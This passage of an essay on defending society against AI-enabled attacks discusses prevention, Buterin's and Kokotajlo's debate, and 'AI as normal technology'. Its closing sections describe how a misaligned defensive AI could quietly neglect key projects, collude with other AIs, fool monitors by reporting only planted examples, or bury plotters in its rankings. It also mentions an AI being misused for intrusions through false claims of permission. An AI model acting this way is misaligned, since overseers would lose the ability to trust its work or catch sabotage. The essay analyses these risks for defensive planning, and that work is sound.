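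Defenders still have reason to use these tools, because attackers can use open-weight models whatever defenders do, and defenders know more about their own systems. Automatic bug-finding programs have been freely available for years and have become a standard part of software defence.

### Are attacks at machine speed new?

Hutchins objects to the idea that only AI can stop AI, because attacks have run at machine speed for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes, too fast for any team to stop it by reacting.

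He recommends defences that work before anyone notices an attack. An intruder in an office network usually looks for stored passwords that open other machines. Windows can keep those passwords out of the intruder's reach. Companies can also give each machine a different administrator password and block connections between computers that have no reason to communicate. These measures leave even a fast intruder with far fewer passwords to steal and fewer machines to reach.

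Hutchins adds that existing AI is not very good at breaking into computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, and the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins estimates the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success and says that a criminal could easily hire several people for that. This evidence is already becoming dated, because the model's results were still improving as it used more computing power, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. If the price of this performance fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI in general, each success would cost roughly $600 to $3,200.

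flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on a security blog, accepts Hutchins's advice but not his evidence. He trusts CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure while dismissing the same company's finding that attacks by AI users rose 89%. His claim that criminals rarely use AI rests partly on private experience that nobody else can check. He also leaves out an amateur in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies, mostly by typing very short requests and claiming to have permission. The campaign against print-management software is another counterexample.

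Slammer's speed is also weak evidence about preparation. The worm spread in minutes, but someone had to write it first, and it did the same thing to every computer it reached. AI agents can shorten the writing and adapt the attack to each victim. This weakens Hutchins's historical argument more than his advice. A school that had taken its print software off the internet would have been safe from that campaign however quickly the agents wrote their attack.

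These preventive defences have existed for years, yet ransomware still succeeds. Hutchins himself says this is because many executives find prevention expensive and disruptive and buy monitoring instead.

### Does prevention work outside computing?

Some threats similarly depend on a step that defenders can protect in advance. A bank can require two employees to approve every large transfer. If a persuasive AI had a 10% chance of deceiving each of them independently, it would deceive both 1% of the time. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which hinders a would-be bioterrorist no matter how quickly AI wrote the plan.

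Disinformation can't be blocked at a single point. A free society can't block every channel through which people might hear a false claim, and a government with the power to do so could use that power against its critics. Prevention is also weak against people who control the safeguards. Dividing command of the army among several officials makes a coup harder, but a president who is planning one may be able to replace those officials.

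People cannot fix a weakness that nobody has thought of. Slammer and WannaCry exploited kinds of flaws that experts understood well, but a much more intelligent AI might find methods that no person has considered.

### Would defences advance as well?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that in accounts of AI takeover, often only one side benefits from progress. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) discusses a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of the scenario's endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin asks why a world with such medicine would have barely improved its defences against disease.

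He estimates that three measures could cut the spread of airborne diseases 10 to 20 times:

| Measure | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|
| Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light | 4 times |
| Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected | 3 times |
| Treatments that strengthen the immune system in general | 1.5 times |
| All three | 18 times |

Buterin says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that number to one or fewer, and an outbreak would die out. A tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would still spread.

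The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures. If only half of all infections happened in places with better air, the fourfold improvement there would cut total infections by a factor of only 1.6, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. The three measures together would then reduce infections about sevenfold. That could stop many diseases but not measles, and an attacker could design a disease with these defences in mind.

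Buterin accepts that a biological war waged by AI would be extremely dangerous even with good defences. But he thinks a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI that would lose a comfortable position if the attack failed.

He is similarly hopeful about defending against hacking and persuasion. Developers could eventually use AI to find and remove the flaws in critical software before releasing it. People could also use a personal AI adviser that warns them about manipulation, so a persuasive AI would face both of them together. A few thousand officials and engineers may make the most important decisions, so giving them advisers first would already help.

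His plan works only if Consensus-1 does not already control the police and other physical security everywhere, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and has not convinced people that they don't need defences. He therefore prefers measures that make everyone harder to hurt ("armor the sheep") to a central authority that hunts for attackers, because a hostile AI could take over that authority.

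### Is the second-best AI good enough?

In his reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that defences could defeat any particular plan if a rival company had a trustworthy AI to build them, but he expects power to be too concentrated by then. He thinks leading companies may merge or drive out their competitors, and that a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI. He doubts this will happen, because making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months.

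How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI's abilities doubled every year, a system six months behind would be about 1.4 times weaker than the leader. If they doubled every month, it would be 64 times weaker. Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the ratio between rivals' abilities stays the same under steady exponential growth, but increases if growth is faster than exponential. A single breakthrough that multiplied the leader's abilities could widen the gap even more.

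The researcher Tom Davidson, commenting on Kokotajlo's reply, thinks a six-month delay would be acceptable because building defences and taking over the world would both require years of physical work. Answering a related point, Kokotajlo says that surviving the first strike might not be enough. For example, France could protect its power grid from hacking and still lose a war against robots built by the American and Chinese economies.

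Kokotajlo also points out that people can't always protect themselves in advance. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all the time.

Buterin makes a good case that a sudden, complete victory would be harder than the scenario suggests. He says less about who would install the defences in time. Many of his measures were technically possible in 2025, but most buildings still don't have them.

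### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, recommend a similar policy for different reasons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, rather than on limiting who can have powerful AI.

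Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on information the AI model doesn't have. The same persuasive email could be advertising or fraud, depending on how the customer uses it. They conclude that defences should focus on the places where harm would occur. Email filters and browser warnings, for example, protect against fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They think such defences would also help against misaligned AI, although they consider a catastrophe from it speculative.

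Slow adoption of AI does not protect anyone from attackers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from May 2026, notes that an attacker can cause harm without going through organisational adoption. Schools, hospitals and power companies must go through it, so slow adoption can favour the attacker. The paper calls for public money to help such organisations use AI to find and repair their weaknesses.

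The follow-up answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he concluded that its unpredictable dangers could justify banning the sale of some models. They reply that governments can track the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They argue that bans would gain a few months at most and would have to become steadily stricter. They admit that governments have done little about resilience so far. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local organisations to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company.

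The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, thinks this approach works only while AI remains fairly weak. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided computer users into those whose enemy is Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password stops an ordinary criminal, but Mossad would find another way in. Spy agencies know this, so they also check whether their own staff are loyal. By analogy, people facing a very capable AI would need to know its goals, because they could not rely on blocking everything it might try.

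The two sides mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since matched professional forecasters and outperformed professional fundraisers. Neither result refutes the prediction, because AI only equalled the forecasters, and donating a few pence is only slightly against a person's interests. But human ability now looks less like an upper limit than it did in 2025.

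Early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and better hospital security make sense on either view, because they would help against a criminal or a superintelligence. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, even argues that AI's abnormality makes it more important not to slow down defensive work. The views conflict over open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour because they prevent a few companies from controlling AI. They acknowledge that wide access might also make a superintelligence harder to control.

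### How long does a head start last?

A company can give defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Attackers may then have to wait until someone releases an open-weight model that is equally good. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. They trailed by six to seven months in hacking ability. The defenders' head start is shorter if someone steals the model, or if the company begins selling it and its safeguards fail to stop misuse.

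Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox within six months, but that was not enough time for the volunteers who maintain open-source software to patch most of the flaws that Anthropic reported.

Slower institutions would gain even less from a delayed release. The EU, for example, had not opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in after four months. Fitting air filters in a country's schools and offices would probably take years. A delay is therefore most useful when defenders already have the staff, money and authority to act.

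Making decisions in advance can save time without requiring a lead in AI. Hutchins wants companies to disconnect a computer automatically when an alarm strongly suggests that someone is stealing passwords, and to investigate afterwards. Suppose a false alarm costs one employee an hour of work, while a successful attack stops 1,000 employees from working for three weeks, or 120,000 hours in total. Disconnecting the computer would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 100,000 was real. (These numbers are also invented.)

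Automatic rules work best when people can easily undo a mistake. A company can reconnect a computer in minutes, but wrongly shutting down a power grid could kill people. An opponent who knows the rule can also exploit it, for example by faking signs of a break-in so that a hospital disconnects its own machines. For more serious measures, governments could agree in advance who decides and on what evidence, as Nigeria had done before Ebola arrived, and leave the decision itself to a person.

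### What if the defensive AI is misaligned?

Faster defences help only if the AI that builds them is trying to protect people. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the world will need "powerful, aligned AI for defense", but that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Kokotajlo describes how a powerful but misaligned AI could undermine the defence without openly refusing to help. It could run many impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that might stop it. Its owners would see plenty of useful work and have no obvious reason to suspect it.

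Davidson suggests that a company test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for a list. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI should have found but didn't, that would be a warning. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what such a gap meant. He says that outside experts could easily list things OpenAI should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that the company does few of them, but the public has not concluded that it is evil. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replies that pressure works better when it is nearly unanimous. Kokotajlo grants that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different position, but he expects the company's leaders to trust the AI.

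Using AIs from several companies would help if their faults were different. The researcher Abram Demski points out that companies train their models with similar methods and data, so the models may share faults. Finnveden adds that several misaligned AIs might cooperate to take power and divide the gains. Davidson thinks one of them might prefer to expose the others for a reward, which people could credibly promise by using contracts and courts. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which AI was telling the truth.

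Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine the inside of a model, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Experience so far is mixed. When Anthropic had Claude search for its own break-ins, Claude found all the known ones. But it had not tried to hide them, and some other monitors still missed one. A company can test a monitor by planting examples of misconduct, but a misaligned monitor that recognised the planted examples could report those and ignore the real ones.

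The problem is smaller when people can check the result without trusting the AI that produced it. A simple program can check a mathematical proof, engineers can test whether a patch blocks an attack, and an instrument can measure how well a filter cleans the air. But officials have no comparable way to check an AI's advice about which of a thousand suspicious customers to investigate first. A misaligned AI could protect a plot by ranking the customers involved near the bottom of the list.
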